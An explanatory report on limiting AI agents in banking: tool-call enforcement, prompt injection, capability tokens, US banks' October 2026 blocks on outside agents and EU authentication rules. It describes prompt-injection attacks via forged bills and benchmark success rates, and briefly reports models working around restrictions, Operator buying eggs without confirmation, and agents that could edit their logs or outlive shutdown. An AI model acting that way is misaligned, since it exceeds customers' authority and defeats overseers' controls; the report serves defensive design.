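# Technical limits on what AI agents can do in finance, health care and critical infrastructure

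## How an agent's actions can be limited from outside the model

An AI agent is a system in which an AI model chooses and carries out actions through software tools, with some independence from a person. For example, a bank customer can ask an agent to pay a bill, and a nurse can ask one to fetch a lab result. An organisation that runs an agent can limit it in two ways. It can give the model instructions, which influence what the model attempts, or it can put a control between the model's choice and the effect of that choice. The control may be a program that checks each request, a credential that covers only certain operations, a person who must agree or, in a factory, a physical device that stops a valve from opening too far. These outside controls work whatever the model attempts, provided that every route to the effect runs through them.

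### From the instruction to the bank

Suppose a customer types "pay this month's electricity bill" into an assistant on a phone. The assistant consists of a model, which takes in text and produces text, and an application, which is ordinary software that gives the model its input and acts on its output. Along with the customer's words, the application sends the model a list of available tools and the required format for requesting each one. The application can limit what the model does by leaving tools off this list. If the list includes a tool for reading bills but none for making payments, the model cannot order a payment.

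The model then asks for the bill through a tool call, a single request to outside software. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers who build on the company's model Claude, the model never runs anything itself. It emits a structured request, the application runs the operation, and the result goes back into the conversation. So the application can restrict the data at this step, for instance by opening only one mail folder.

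After receiving the text of the bill, the model produces another tool call, to pay the power company $84.20 from the checking account. This call is only text until the application acts on it. The application can check the call against fixed rules, such as a list of permitted payees, and refuse it. It can also require human approval, which means that a person, in this case the customer, reviews the proposed action and decides whether the software may carry it out. The specification of the Model Context Protocol (2026), a standard for connecting models to tools, recommends that a person always be able to deny a tool call, but leaves the design of that step to developers.

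If the request passes, the application attaches a credential and sends the order to the bank's server. The server checks the credential and applies the bank's own rules, such as a daily cap on transfers. Then it moves the money and returns a confirmation to the model, which either makes another tool call or finishes by answering the customer.

An enforcement point is a component outside the model that allows or blocks an action. For a payment, the application and the bank's server are both enforcement points. The application holds the whole conversation and can compare the payment with the customer's request, but the bank does not control the application and has no reason to rely on it. The bank's server is much harder to bypass because the bank holds the money, but it receives only an order and a credential, which show little about what the customer wanted.

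These controls do not cover every action. Anthropic's own servers run some tools, such as web search, and the developer's application usually sees the call only after it has finished, so the developer's main control is whether to switch the tool on. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) makes permission checks by tool servers optional. An agent that can operate a web browser may also be able to pay through the bank's website, where a rule on the payment tool has no effect. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a survey of the field, adds that a permission at one boundary does not carry over to the next. For example, permission to read the bill does not include permission to send it to an outside service for analysis.

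### Why an instruction in the prompt is not a limit

A developer could instead write "pay only the power company, and never more than $200" in the prompt, which is the text that the model receives. The model would usually comply, but it also receives the text of the bill, which a stranger may have written. The bill could contain a prompt injection, which is text in a web page, message or document that an agent reads as an instruction and obeys. For example, a forged bill could have a hidden line that names a different bank account.

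Language models are vulnerable to prompt injection because of how they work, David C argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published in December 2025. In SQL injection, an older attack, someone types a database command into a form meant for data, and the database runs it. Engineers can prevent this by sending the command and the data separately, so that the database never runs the data. A language model doesn't separate instructions from data. It receives the developer's rule, the customer's request and a bill from a stranger as one sequence, and predicts what comes next. Developers can mark the untrusted text or train the model to give it less weight. Both make an attack less likely to succeed, but David C doubts that anything will reduce the odds to zero.

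In *BrowseSafe++* (2026), a benchmark of seven agents, fixed prompt injections succeeded on at most 4% of tasks. When the attacker could revise the text in response to the agent, the rate rose to between 31% and 95%, depending on the model. Among attacks that aimed to change something in an application, about 8% still succeeded against the most resistant model, Anthropic's Sonnet 5, which is too high a rate for bank payments.

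Models also overstep when nobody is attacking them. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described Claude acting in unintended ways on real websites, some run by US government agencies. Anthropic considered the real-world impact minimal. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reported that most of the cases were forms of what Anthropic calls persistence, in which the model could not complete a task as given and worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

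David C therefore advises designers to assume that anyone who can get text in front of the model has direct access to every tool it can call, and to ask what the worst outcome would be. If the organisation could not tolerate that outcome, a language model may be the wrong choice for the job. Otherwise, protection has to come mainly from deterministic safeguards, which are ordinary programs that always give the same answer to the same request and contain no language model for an attacker to manipulate.

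There is some evidence that such safeguards work. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) reports tests of Progent, a program that compares each tool call with written rules. Progent cut the attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack adapted to it did no better, succeeding 2.6% of the time. That was one weak attack on one weak model, and the paper treats resistance to a serious attacker as unproven. Such a check also blocks only what its rules forbid. If the rules allow payments below $200 to anyone, an injected payment of $150 goes through.

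### Signatures, hashes and tokens

The bank's server can use cryptography to check which requests carry the customer's permission. One tool for this is the hash, a short value that a fixed formula computes from a text of any length. Changing $84.20 to $94.20 in a payment order produces an unrelated hash. A good formula also makes it impractical to find two texts with the same hash, so the hash can stand in for the text.

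A digital signature is a value made with a secret key that lets anyone check who approved a message and that it has not changed. The signer has two linked keys, a secret one and a public one. To sign a message *m*, the signer's software computes the hash H(*m*) and then

*s* = Sign(secret key, H(*m*)).

Anyone who has the message, the signature *s* and the public key can recompute H(*m*) and run Verify(public key, H(*m*), *s*), which returns yes or no. If someone changes a single character of the message, the hash differs and Verify returns no. For example, the customer's phone signs "pay the power company $84.20 by 15 December", and the bank checks the signature against the public key it has on file.

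If the secret key has stayed with its owner, a valid signature proves who approved which text. The customer therefore cannot easily deny the order in a later dispute. The signature does not show that the payment is wise, that the bill is genuine or that the customer understood the text. Someone who taps "approve" under a model-written summary may be signing an order that differs from the summary. A signature also does not show that the order is new, because a copy of a signed message verifies just as well as the original. The signed payment mandates in Google's Agent Payments Protocol rely on signatures of this kind and have the same strength and limits.

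Customers do not want to sign every request, so services also issue access tokens. An access token is a credential that lets software use a service without the user's password, usually for a limited time and purpose. For example, the assistant might hold a token that works at the customer's bank for an hour. The token's scope specifies which data or operations it covers, such as "read balances" or "make payments".

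Scopes are often coarse, and detail can be lost when software turns a person's wishes into a token. Zhou and Zhang give the example of a user who allows an agent to send one summary to one colleague, Alice. The system records this correctly but issues a token with the scope "send mail". The mail server correctly accepts the token as valid and delivers the summary to anyone the agent names. Zhou and Zhang propose testing whether the user's approved policy allows every effect that the tokens and checks let through. Delivery to a second person, Bob, fails this test even though each component has followed its own rules.

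### The confused deputy

Coarse permissions allow a failure that long predates language models. In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy tells a "nearly true" story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its users could run a compiler, a program that translates code, and name a file to receive debugging output. The engineers had given the compiler permission to write files in its home directory so that it could store usage statistics there. The same directory held the company's billing records. One user learned the name of the billing file and told the compiler to send the debugging output to it. The user didn't have permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, so it overwrote the billing records.

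This is the confused deputy problem, in which someone tricks a program with broad authority into using that authority on their behalf. The compiler had both its own permission and the user's, and could not specify which one it was using for which file. Hardy's colleagues added a command for switching between the two, but soon found that some programs needed more than two sources of authority. Checking file names against a forbidden list was no better, because the list would never be complete.

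Like the compiler, an agent that pays bills acts with someone else's authority, in this case the customer's authority at the bank, while taking in text from strangers. If a forged bill redirects a payment, the bank still makes it because the agent's token is valid. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies because, unlike the compiler, which engineers could repair, they have no dependable way to separate the customer's wishes from the stranger's. One response, which the article credits to an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, is to lower the agent's privileges to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing. Under this rule, the agent should have no payment tool while it reads mail from unknown senders. The rule is sound, but it severely limits an agent whose task is to read bills and then pay them.

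Hardy's remedy was the capability, a reference that both identifies a resource and authorises its use. The user would have given the compiler a capability for one output file, and the compiler would have written to that file without looking up any name. Agents usually use a capability token, which is signed and permits a named action on a named resource under stated conditions, such as "pay the power company, account ending 4471, up to $100, before 15 December". A forged bill can still cause the model holding this token to request a payment to another account, but the bank will refuse it.

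*Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (Subramanian and Sengupta, 2026) shows how such tokens could pass between agents. In its scenario, a traveller gives a coordinating agent a signed token with a budget of $5,000 for a trip to Paris. The coordinator then issues a flight agent a token with a budget of $1,500 and permission to hold seats but not buy them. This is called attenuation, which means that a permission can be narrowed when it is passed on but never widened. The airline's server follows the chain of signatures back to the traveller and refuses the request if any token grants more than the one before it.

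The token in this design also identifies the agent it belongs to. Before acting, a service can send the agent a random string to sign, and a thief who has copied the token but lacks the agent's key cannot produce a valid signature. A separate wallet program holds the keys and keeps them out of the model's text, so an injected instruction cannot make the model reveal them. The instruction could still make the model send the wallet a request to use the keys, so the wallet needs its own rules.

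### What a limit can restrict

An access token that lets an agent pay an electricity bill can be limited by action, amount, time and number of uses. It might allow payments but not changes of address, cap each payment at $100, and expire after an hour. Without a limit on the number of uses, the agent could still make ten payments of $99 within that hour.

Limits on data cover both what an agent may read and where it may send what it has read. Limits on sending matter more, because nobody can recall information once it has reached a recipient. Some research designs, such as CaMeL, label data so that checks can depend on where each value came from. The agent's plan also affects how much access it needs. Extracting the amount from one bill on the phone requires far less access than uploading the whole mailbox to a hosted service, and Zhou and Zhang argue that trimming the permissions of the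 second plan is a poor substitute for choosing the first.

A server can check the action, the expiry time and the size of a single payment by comparing the request with the token. To check totals and counts, it also needs a record of earlier actions. Zhou and Zhang describe an agent that is allowed to buy one item and delegates the job to two others. Each stays within its own limit of one item, and the user ends up with two. Attenuation does not prevent this. The coordinator in the Paris example could give four agents $1,500 each, with every token narrower than its parent, and together they could spend $6,000 when the budget is $5,000. A shared record prevents this if each agent has to reserve part of the limit before acting. The check and the reservation must happen in one indivisible step so that two agents cannot both reserve the last of the limit.

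If a bank's confirmation never arrives, an agent may order the payment again. Ordinary software deals with this by giving both attempts the same identifier, so that the service can recognise the second as a repeat. But an agent may change its plan after the delay and split the payment or switch to another tool, and then the identifiers no longer match.

Withdrawing a permission early is harder than letting it expire. A service that checks only a token's signature will keep accepting it after the customer cancels it, until it expires. The service can check an online register before each use, which slows every transaction, or the issuer can make tokens that last about five minutes and require the agent to keep renewing them. Subramanian and Sengupta think the online check is worth the delay in most cases. Even a prompt cancellation stops only later requests. If the payment order has already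 gone to the bank and no reply has arrived, the agent's software has to treat the $84.20 as possibly spent until the bank confirms the outcome, even if the token has been cancelled.

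## US banks restrict outside AI agents in customer accounts, October 2026

A bank can apply a token's limits only if the agent presents a token. In October 2026 several large US banks and brokers said they were blocking agents that logged in with customers' passwords instead. Many of those customers had chosen to use the agents. The blocks started a dispute over who decides what an agent may do with a customer's money, and who pays when it makes a mistake.

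### What the banks did and what they had seen

In September 2026 Meta launched Muse, a personal assistant that can send emails and book travel. Users can link their bank accounts to it through Plaid, a company that carries account data between banks and apps. On 13 October Jamie Dimon, the chief executive of JPMorgan Chase, told investors that the bank would not let "just any outside agent" in. In *'You don't want rogue agents'* (Hong, 2026), a JPMorgan spokesperson said that the bank refuses access when it detects an agent using a customer's banking credentials. The spokesperson added that the bank supports data sharing that the customer has authorised through open-banking providers. This policy appears to allow links like Muse's.

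Other firms took similar positions within days. Bank of America said on 14 October that it would limit agents until it had worked out who is liable for the payments they authorise, and that a person should approve money leaving an account. According to Albu (2026), in *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts*, Citigroup does not let outside agents log in or make transactions on its digital platforms. The broker Charles Schwab announced its own block on 15 October. Beliūnas (2026), in *Banks are locking out AI Agents and shifting the losses to customers*, also names Wells Fargo and Morgan Stanley among the firms restricting agents.

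On 22 October the news site Axios published a more alarming account. Citing unnamed sources, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that major banks had detected outside agents inside customer accounts, and that some agents had contacted call centres or appeared to act independently of their users' instructions. Mills called this access "unauthorized". In most cases the customer had given the agent permission and a password, but the access broke the bank's rules, which usually require customers to log in themselves.

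The evidence that agents exceeded their instructions is thin. Reuters could not immediately verify the Axios report, according to EconoTimes' *JPMorgan Blocks Some Credential-Sharing Services That Let AI Agents Move Money* (2026). A day later, Dunya News' *US banks are blocking third-party AI agents access to customer accounts* (2026) reported that two people familiar with the situation had confirmed the blocking, but it attributed the claim that agents had acted independently only to Axios. Morgan Stanley said it had seen no rogue agents on its platforms. No bank has published a case in which an agent moved a customer's money against instructions.

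Only Schwab gave figures. Its chief executive, Rick Wurster, said the firm might see a particular agent try to log in 30 to 50 times a week (Cohen, 2026, *Schwab CEO says firm is blocking rogue AI agents from client accounts*). Wurster took the low numbers as a sign that few clients want to hand over their credentials. The figures cover only the agents that Schwab recognised, so the true number of attempts could be higher.

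### Why a shared password gives an agent everything

A customer who logs in to a bank's website enters a username and password, and often a one-time code. The bank's server then gives the browser a session cookie, a temporary credential that the browser sends with each later request. The bank built the site for the account's owner, so the cookie isn't restricted to particular tasks, and whoever holds it can usually read balances, send money and add new payees. An agent with the password gets the same access, even if the customer wanted only a summary of last month's spending. The customer's instruction is then the main limit on the agent, and a prompt injection can override it.

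The bank may not notice the agent. It can look for signs of software, such as an unfamiliar device, a connection from a data centre or very fast clicks, but an agent running in the customer's own browser at home shows few of them. Even if the bank recognises the software, it still doesn't know whether the customer asked for a particular transfer. One bank executive told Mills that the bank struggles to tell agents apart and to distinguish those that have the customer's permission from those that don't. Blocking the agents a bank detects therefore stops some that are doing what their users asked, and misses others that look like people.

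Budgeting apps such as Quicken already use a narrower form of access. Typically, the customer signs in on the bank's own page and chooses which accounts to share. The bank then issues an access token for a data interface, a server that answers requests from other companies' software. The bank knows which company is making each request and can cancel that company's token separately. If the token allows only reading, the interface rejects any transfer the agent requests. Mills reports that most banks have authorised read-only access for agents or are moving towards it.

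Read-only access still carries risks. An agent can pass a customer's balances to a stranger. Some data connections also supply the account and routing numbers, which a payment company can use to collect money by direct debit. The token's read-only scope does not limit that payment, because it travels over a separate network and needs its own authorisation.

The banks' read-only interfaces accept no payment orders, but some investment firms have built connections that let an agent do more. Schwab's trial connection began with one AI model, according to EconoTimes' *Schwab Tests Trader AI Access While Barring Model From Moving Money* (2026). Schwab controls the login, and clients can trade but cannot move money through the model. The German firm Scalable Capital lets assistants place trades that the user approves, but bars them from making payments or withdrawals. Robinhood went furthest, announcing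 in May 2026 that customers could connect agents that trade shares and make credit card purchases without approval of each transaction.

A ban on withdrawals protects against an agent sending the balance to a thief, but not against bad trades. An attacker could still profit by tricking the agent into buying a thinly traded share that the attacker wants to sell.

### Who pays for an agent's mistake

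Regulation E, the main US rule on electronic transfers from consumer accounts, limits what customers lose to unauthorised transfers and makes the bank bear the rest. A customer who reports a stolen card or password within two business days of discovering the theft loses at most $50. Reporting later can raise the loss to $500, and a customer who doesn't report an unauthorised transfer within 60 days of the statement showing it can lose more.

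A transfer is unauthorised under the rule if someone other than the customer starts it without actual authority and the customer gets no benefit from it. The rule makes an exception for transfers by a person to whom the customer has given the means of access. According to the rule's official commentary, a customer who lends a card to a relative is fully liable if the relative takes more than agreed, until the customer tells the bank that the relative no longer has permission. If the exception applies to agents, the customer would have to pay when an agent with a shared password sends $2,000 instead of $200. A person in the banking industry gave Dunya News the same reading.

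Regulation E does not fit AI agents exactly. It defines a person as a human being or an organisation, which could cover the company that runs an agent but not the software itself. It is less clear who the "person" is when the agent runs on the customer's own computer. A hacked agent raises a different problem, because the customer gave the password to the agent, not to the thief.

Banks have tried to settle these questions by contract. Wells Fargo's new terms, which took effect on 24 November, treat any instruction from an agent as the customer's own, "without further verification", according to *Wells Fargo's New Rule* (Faisal, 2026). Citi's revised terms hold the customer responsible even if someone hacks the agent, according to *씨티은행, AI 에이전트가 해킹당해도 고객 책임…JP모건·PNC 이어 약관 고쳤다* (송, 2026), an article on the Korean news site Wikitree.

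Such terms may not always be enforceable, because the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, the law behind Regulation E, bars contracts that waive a consumer's rights under it. If a court decides that a transfer by a hacked agent is unauthorised, the bank cannot use its terms to avoid the cost. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* expect agents to test the limits of consumer protection law. PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026) reports that the state is examining whether major banks are unfairly shifting these losses to customers.

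### The dispute over access

The banks have outside support on security. Andrew Shikiar, who heads the FIDO Alliance, which sets login standards, told Daly (2026), in *Why Major Banks Are Reining in Agentic AI*, that banks are right to limit agents until agents can prove who authorised them and for what. Signed payment mandates are one attempt to provide that proof. Some of the incidents that alarmed the banks are less relevant to these restrictions. Hong cites a criminal campaign in which three AI agents allegedly breached at least 27 organisations and took more than 600,000 card records. Those agents belonged to attackers, so a ban on customers' assistants would not have stopped them.

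The banks also have money at stake. US checking accounts pay 0.1% on average, and an agent could move idle cash to accounts that pay 3.3% to 5%. JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo together hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that pay no interest. Albu cites an estimate by the chief economist of Apollo, an investment firm, that paying 3% on all of it would cost the three banks $47 billion a year, close to half their combined earnings. That is an extreme case, since customers keep some of this cash to pay bills. But lenders have raised the movement of deposits with regulators, so their concerns go beyond security.

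The same movement of cash is a reason for customers to want an agent. A read-only agent can point out a better rate, but the customer has to make the transfer, and many people never do. Fintech firms and agent developers want to sell that convenience, and they have reason to distrust banks that control access while competing with them. Colliander (2026), in *Bankerna*, noted that several of the largest US banks tightened their terms while building their own assistants. Beliūnas expects the banks to sell access to outside agents eventually, and reports that some banks now blocking agents are helping to design Meta's official method of access. Meta and the software company Sierra are developing a standard called Poppy, which would let an agent identify itself to a company and show that it has the customer's permission.

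The two sides disagree less about passwords than they appear to in public. Bank executives told Mills that customers will want agents and that the industry needs a middle ground. The two sides still disagree on whether a bank must offer an agent a narrow permission to pay, and on what terms.

US open-banking law does not settle whether banks can restrict outside AI agents. Section 1033 of the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 financial reform law, gives consumers a right to their financial data in electronic form. In 2024, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issued a rule requiring banks to share this data free of charge with companies the consumer had authorised, through a separate interface that does not accept the customer's password. Banks sued, and in October 2025 a federal court stopped the bureau from enforcing the rule while the bureau reconsidered it.

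By early August 2026 the Trump administration was reviewing a new open-banking proposal, according to Berry's *What we know about the CFPB's forthcoming open-banking rule* (2026). PYMNTS's *CFPB Open Banking Rewrite Could Put Data-Access Fees at Center* (2026) reported that the proposal would lift the ban on charging for data access. Experts told Berry that either banks or fintech firms would sue, depending on the fees (*CFPB's open-banking plan likely to ignite new legal battle*, 2026). High fees could make even read-only agents expensive to run. But the 2024 rule covered data, including the account details needed for a payment, and did not require banks to carry out an outside agent's transfer order. Even a successful claim under Section 1033 would not give a developer the right to make an agent's payments through a bank's interface.

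### Limits on the banks' own agents

Banks have more control over the agents they run themselves, because they issue the credentials. Several tightened that control after a series of incidents, beginning in June 2026, in which AI models bypassed restrictions. One incident was at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. None affected a bank, but large and mid-sized banks set up teams to study how the models had bypassed the restrictions. The News International's *S banks go on the defensive for tighter controls against AI agents* (2026) summarises a Reuters report, based on unnamed sources, about the changes.

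The banks are shortening the time an agent can run and capping how much work it can do, which limits the damage from an unnoticed error. They give agents their own restricted credentials and keep test systems separate from live ones. They are also putting passwords and activity logs out of the agents' reach. An agent that could edit its own log could remove the evidence investigators need to find out what it did.

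Switching off an agent's model may not stop other programs the agent has started. Banks are therefore reviewing kill switches that disconnect an agent from other systems and identify the processes it created. They are also testing backups for loan processing, fraud detection and financial-crime reviews. A bank with no backup might hesitate to use the switch, because stopping the agent would also stop the work it does.

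Some of these controls existed before 2026, and the report gives no results from the tests. The banks are also studying how to detect an agent that starts using a human employee's credentials, so they face a version of the password problem in their own systems.

### Financial infrastructure as a checkpoint

The October restrictions resemble a proposal by Peter Denton, who works in the Bank of England's payments operations division. He made it in *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?*, a post on a staff blog whose views are not necessarily the Bank's. Denton argues that an agent needs money to do much in the world, such as hire people or rent computers, and that most money passes through a small number of banks and payment networks. Those institutions can already observe and block transactions, as they do under sanctions and money-laundering rules. Withdrawing an agent's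 access could therefore work as a kill switch even when the agent runs on many computers in several countries.

Denton suggests a two-tier system in which people keep their present freedom and agents face extra controls. These might include a register of agent-controlled wallets, caps on the value or number of payments, alerts for unusual activity and powers to cut agents off in an emergency. Regulators could relax the controls if fears about agents proved exaggerated. Agents could use cryptocurrency to avoid the banks, but Denton argues that most economic activity still depends on regulated finance and that authorities can watch the exchanges that convert cryptocurrency into ordinary money.

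The American case supports the point about concentration, because a handful of firms restricted agents for millions of customers within about two weeks, without a new law. Their offer of read-only access for agents and full access for people is a rough version of the two tiers. The weak point is detection. Denton counts financial activity as detectable, but when a customer shares a password with an agent, the bank can see a payment and often cannot tell that the agent made it. A register or a spending cap for agents has no effect on an agent that the bank mistakes for a customer.

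In Denton's own example of a misbehaving agent, OpenAI's Operator spent $31 on a dozen eggs for a journalist without asking for confirmation. A payment network would have had difficulty catching this, because the purchase would have looked like an ordinary grocery order, well below any likely cap.

How well the checkpoint works also depends on who runs it. Denton imagines central banks, consumer regulators or a new authority running it, but in October each firm set its own policy and had deposits to protect. Robinhood allows agents that Schwab blocks, so a customer who wants an agent to trade can move the account. This competition is useful if the agent is safe, but it means one firm's refusal does not work as a kill switch.

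## Europe's rule that a payment approval must name the amount and the payee

In the United States, each bank decides what an outside agent may do in a customer's account. The European Union settled part of that question by law before such agents existed. When a customer pays online, the bank normally must get the customer's approval for a specific amount and payee, and must refuse the payment if either changes afterwards. Lawmakers wrote the rule to stop thieves, but it applies no matter what software prepares the payment, so it also limits agents.

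The duty comes from Article 97 of the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2015/2366* (2015), known as PSD2. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) sets out the details. It took effect in September 2019, but regulators delayed enforcement for online card payments until the end of 2020.

### Two factors and a single-use code

Strong customer authentication requires at least two of three kinds of evidence: something the customer knows (such as a password), has (such as a phone) or is (such as a fingerprint). A successful check produces an authentication code, which the bank may accept only once. Nobody should be able to forge a code or work out a new one from an old one. The bank has to block the customer, at least temporarily, after at most five failed attempts in a row.

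The factors must also be independent, so that a thief who obtains one does not also obtain another. A phone that both stores a key and reads a fingerprint needs separate secure areas for the software that handles them. A customer who gives an agent both a banking password and access to the text messages that carry one-time codes has put both factors in one place. A key locked in the phone's hardware and released by a fingerprint is much harder to hand over.

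Reading an account requires less authentication than making a payment. A customer can connect a licensed account information service, which collects data from banks, and authenticate once. For the next 180 days, the service can fetch the balance and the last 90 days of transactions without the customer authenticating again, unless the bank has documented reasons to suspect fraud and asks for authentication sooner. An agent using such a service can therefore monitor an account for months after one approval. PSD2 also obliges banks to accept payment orders from licensed payment initiation services, which send orders on a customer's behalf, but each payment still needs authentication or an exemption.

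### How the code is tied to one payment

For remote payments, the code must also be specific to the amount and payee the customer agreed to, a requirement called dynamic linking. The Commission's rules do not prescribe a formula, but a digital signature can meet it. The customer's phone signs the amount, the payee and an order number, and the bank verifies the signature against the order it is about to carry out.

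Suppose an agent prepares a payment of €84.20 to the power company's account, which ends in 4471. The bank's app shows the amount and the payee, the customer approves with a fingerprint, and the phone signs the order. Malicious software then changes the account in the order to one ending in 9020. The signature no longer matches the order, so the bank rejects the payment. The bank would also reject it if the software changed only the amount, to €842.

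Dynamic linking protects the order only from the moment of approval, so a customer who approves a forged bill without looking still produces a valid code. Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have also had to compare the payee's name with the account number before sending a euro transfer, according to The Portugal Brief's *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back* (2026). If the two don't match, the customer gets a warning but can ignore it.

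The bank also has to protect the information on the approval screen from tampering. The agent's summary in a chat window does not meet this standard, because the bank cannot vouch for it.

A customer who approves a batch of bills produces one code, which is specific to the total and the listed payees. The Commission's rules do not require this code to fix each payee's share, so a bank that met only the minimum requirements could let an agent move money between the bills without changing the total. If the final price of a card payment is unknown, as with a hotel stay, the code covers the maximum amount the customer agrees to have blocked on the card.

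### Which payments can skip the code

The Commission's rules let banks skip authentication for certain payments. Under most of these exemptions, the bank can still ask for a code. The level of control depends partly on the payment and partly on the payer's history.

The exemption for small online payments covers amounts up to €30. The bank must also limit earlier payments made since the last authentication, and can choose to cap either their total at €100 or their number at five. Contactless payments in shops have higher limits of €50 per payment and €150 in total, but the alternative cap is still five payments.

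A customer can also give the bank a list of trusted payees. Adding a payee requires authentication, but later payments of any amount to that payee can go through without it. For a series of payments of the same amount to the same payee, such as rent, the customer authenticates only the first. Transfers between a customer's own accounts at the same bank are also exempt. An agent could therefore move idle cash into a savings account at the same bank without asking, but moving it to another bank that pays more interest would need a code, unless the customer had listed that account as trusted or another exemption applied.

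The exemption for low-risk payments depends on the fraud rate of the bank or other payment provider. The provider calculates this rate by dividing the value of its fraudulent remote payments by the value of all its remote payments of the same type over a quarter. A lower rate allows it to exempt larger payments.

| Largest payment that can skip authentication | Highest fraud rate for cards | Highest fraud rate for transfers |
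|---|---|---|
| €100 | 0.13% | 0.015% |
| €250 | 0.06% | 0.01% |
| €500 | 0.01% | 0.005% |

A rate of 0.01% means €1 of fraud in every €10,000. The provider must also score the risk of each payment in real time and check for signs of fraud, including unusual spending by the payer, an unfamiliar device, malware and a high-risk location. Auditors check its method and its reported rates at least once a year. A provider whose rate stays above the limit for two quarters in a row loses the exemption at that level. If fraud involving agents kept a bank above the limit for that long, the bank would have to ask its other customers to approve payments more often.

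Three payments by one agent show how the exemptions work:

- **A €12 grocery order.** The agent has already made four payments of €26 since the customer last authenticated, a total of €104. A bank that counts euros must ask for a code under this exemption. A bank that counts payments can let the order through.
- **An €84.20 electricity bill, paid by transfer.** The amount is too high for the small-payment exemption, and it changes every month, so the recurring-payment exemption does not fit. The bank can skip the code if the power company is on the trusted list. Otherwise it can do so only if its fraud rate for transfers is at most 0.015% and the payment looks normal.
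- **A €400 flight, paid by card.** The provider's fraud rate for cards is 0.05%, which allows exemptions up to €250. The customer has to authenticate.

The trusted list is the most useful of these exemptions for an agent that pays bills, because an injected instruction cannot make the agent send money to a new payee under this exemption. It does not prevent the agent from overpaying a payee on the list, such as the power company.

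### Can an agent pay while the user is away?

An agent can easily comply if it prepares a payment and waits for the customer to approve it in the bank's app. An agent that acts alone needs an exemption or an approval given in advance, because it cannot supply a fingerprint and a customer who gives it the other authentication factors defeats their purpose.

Advance approval works only if the customer already knows the payee and the amount. An instruction such as "buy two concert tickets for under €200 from whichever seller has them first" provides no payee or exact price to put into the code. Google's Agent Payments Protocol distinguishes an open mandate, which sets conditions for a later purchase, from a closed mandate, which covers a specific purchase. Only the closed mandate resembles what dynamic linking requires.

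PSD2 treats consent and authentication as separate requirements. A customer can consent to a series of payments, but even if they agreed to the ticket purchase in advance, the bank still has to authenticate them when the agent starts the payment.

Subscriptions avoid this requirement because the merchant starts each later charge. The European Banking Authority (EBA), the EU agency that drafts technical rules for banks, has accepted in its published answers on PSD2 that such charges do not need fresh authentication if the customer authenticated when agreeing to them. An agent could use this arrangement with a shop the customer has already approved. It is less suitable for an agent that chooses among unfamiliar sellers, because the agent acts for the buyer and its purchases would be hard to describe as "merchant-initiated".

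Exemptions for low-risk payments could cover some purchases from new sellers, but an agent that connects from a data centre at 3 a.m. may look like the unusual behaviour that rules an exemption out. Companies can skip strong customer authentication if they use a dedicated corporate payment system that regulators accept as at least as secure. An agent in a corporate treasury could therefore pay suppliers unattended in cases where a consumer's agent could not.

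The law firm Osborne Clarke believes that European law permits agent payments in principle, and that the difficulty is delegating authority in a way that meets existing rules. It expects that regulators may eventually issue guidance or special requirements. Regulation Tomorrow's *EBA factsheet AI Act implications for the EU banking and payments sector* reports that in November 2025 the EBA found no immediate need for new guidelines as a result of the EU AI Act, the bloc's general law on AI. The EBA was assessing how the Act fits with banking law, not whether an agent can authenticate a payment.

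Regulators have a reason not to loosen the requirement. The EBA (2025) and the European Central Bank found that strong customer authentication had helped reduce fraud, although criminals were adapting. One way is to persuade customers to approve the payment themselves, which dynamic linking cannot prevent.

### Who bears the loss

If a customer did not authorise a payment, the bank must refund it by the end of the next business day unless it suspects the customer of fraud. The customer may have to cover up to €50 of the loss from a stolen card or password, or all of it if they were grossly negligent. Giving an unlicensed agent a password and one-time codes could count as gross negligence. A record that someone used the right credentials does not necessarily prove that the customer authorised the payment.

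Under Article 74 of the European Parliament and Council's directive, a customer bears none of the loss from an unauthorised payment if the bank did not require strong customer authentication, unless the customer acted fraudulently. The bank must pay even if the customer was careless, and even if an exemption allowed it to skip the authentication code. If the seller or the seller's payment provider failed to accept authentication, that party must compensate the customer's bank.

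This protection covers only unauthorised payments. If a customer tells an agent to buy running shoes for up to €90 and it buys the wrong size from a trusted shop, the customer still authorised the purchase, so the missing code gives no right to a refund. If the agent spends €280 instead, it is less clear whether the customer authorised the payment. The customer can argue that nobody consented to that amount. The bank can reply that its contract treats the agent's orders as the customer's own, as Wells Fargo's terms do in the United States. PSD2 lets the bank and the customer agree on the form of consent, but the bank cannot use a contract to avoid its duty to refund unauthorised payments. A court would have to decide whether such a clause sets the form of consent or avoids that duty.

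When the seller starts a payment, the customer can also ask for a refund within eight weeks if the approval did not state an exact amount and the charge was higher than the customer could reasonably have expected.

### What the new Payment Services Regulation changes

A new Payment Services Regulation will replace much of PSD2, but it is not yet law. The Council of the EU, which represents the national governments, adopted its position on 29 October 2026 by 27 votes to 0 (Berryman, 2026, *Two EU sites, two clocks*, citing the Council's voting record). A European Parliament committee approved the text on 1 December, and the full Parliament is due to vote on 14 December. The regulation enters into force 20 days after publication and applies 21 months later, so banks will probably follow the current rules until at least the autumn of 2028.

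The regulation keeps strong customer authentication and, according to Arthur Cox's *PSD3 and PSR final compromise texts published*, clarifies when it applies and how to treat payments that merchants initiate. The compromise text in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) also makes technical suppliers, which are companies that support payments without ever holding the money, liable if they fail to support authentication. Their liability is limited to the direct financial damage and cannot exceed the amount of the payment. The text does not count payment initiation services as technical suppliers, so an agent developer that sends customers' orders to their banks could not avoid the licensing rules by calling itself one.

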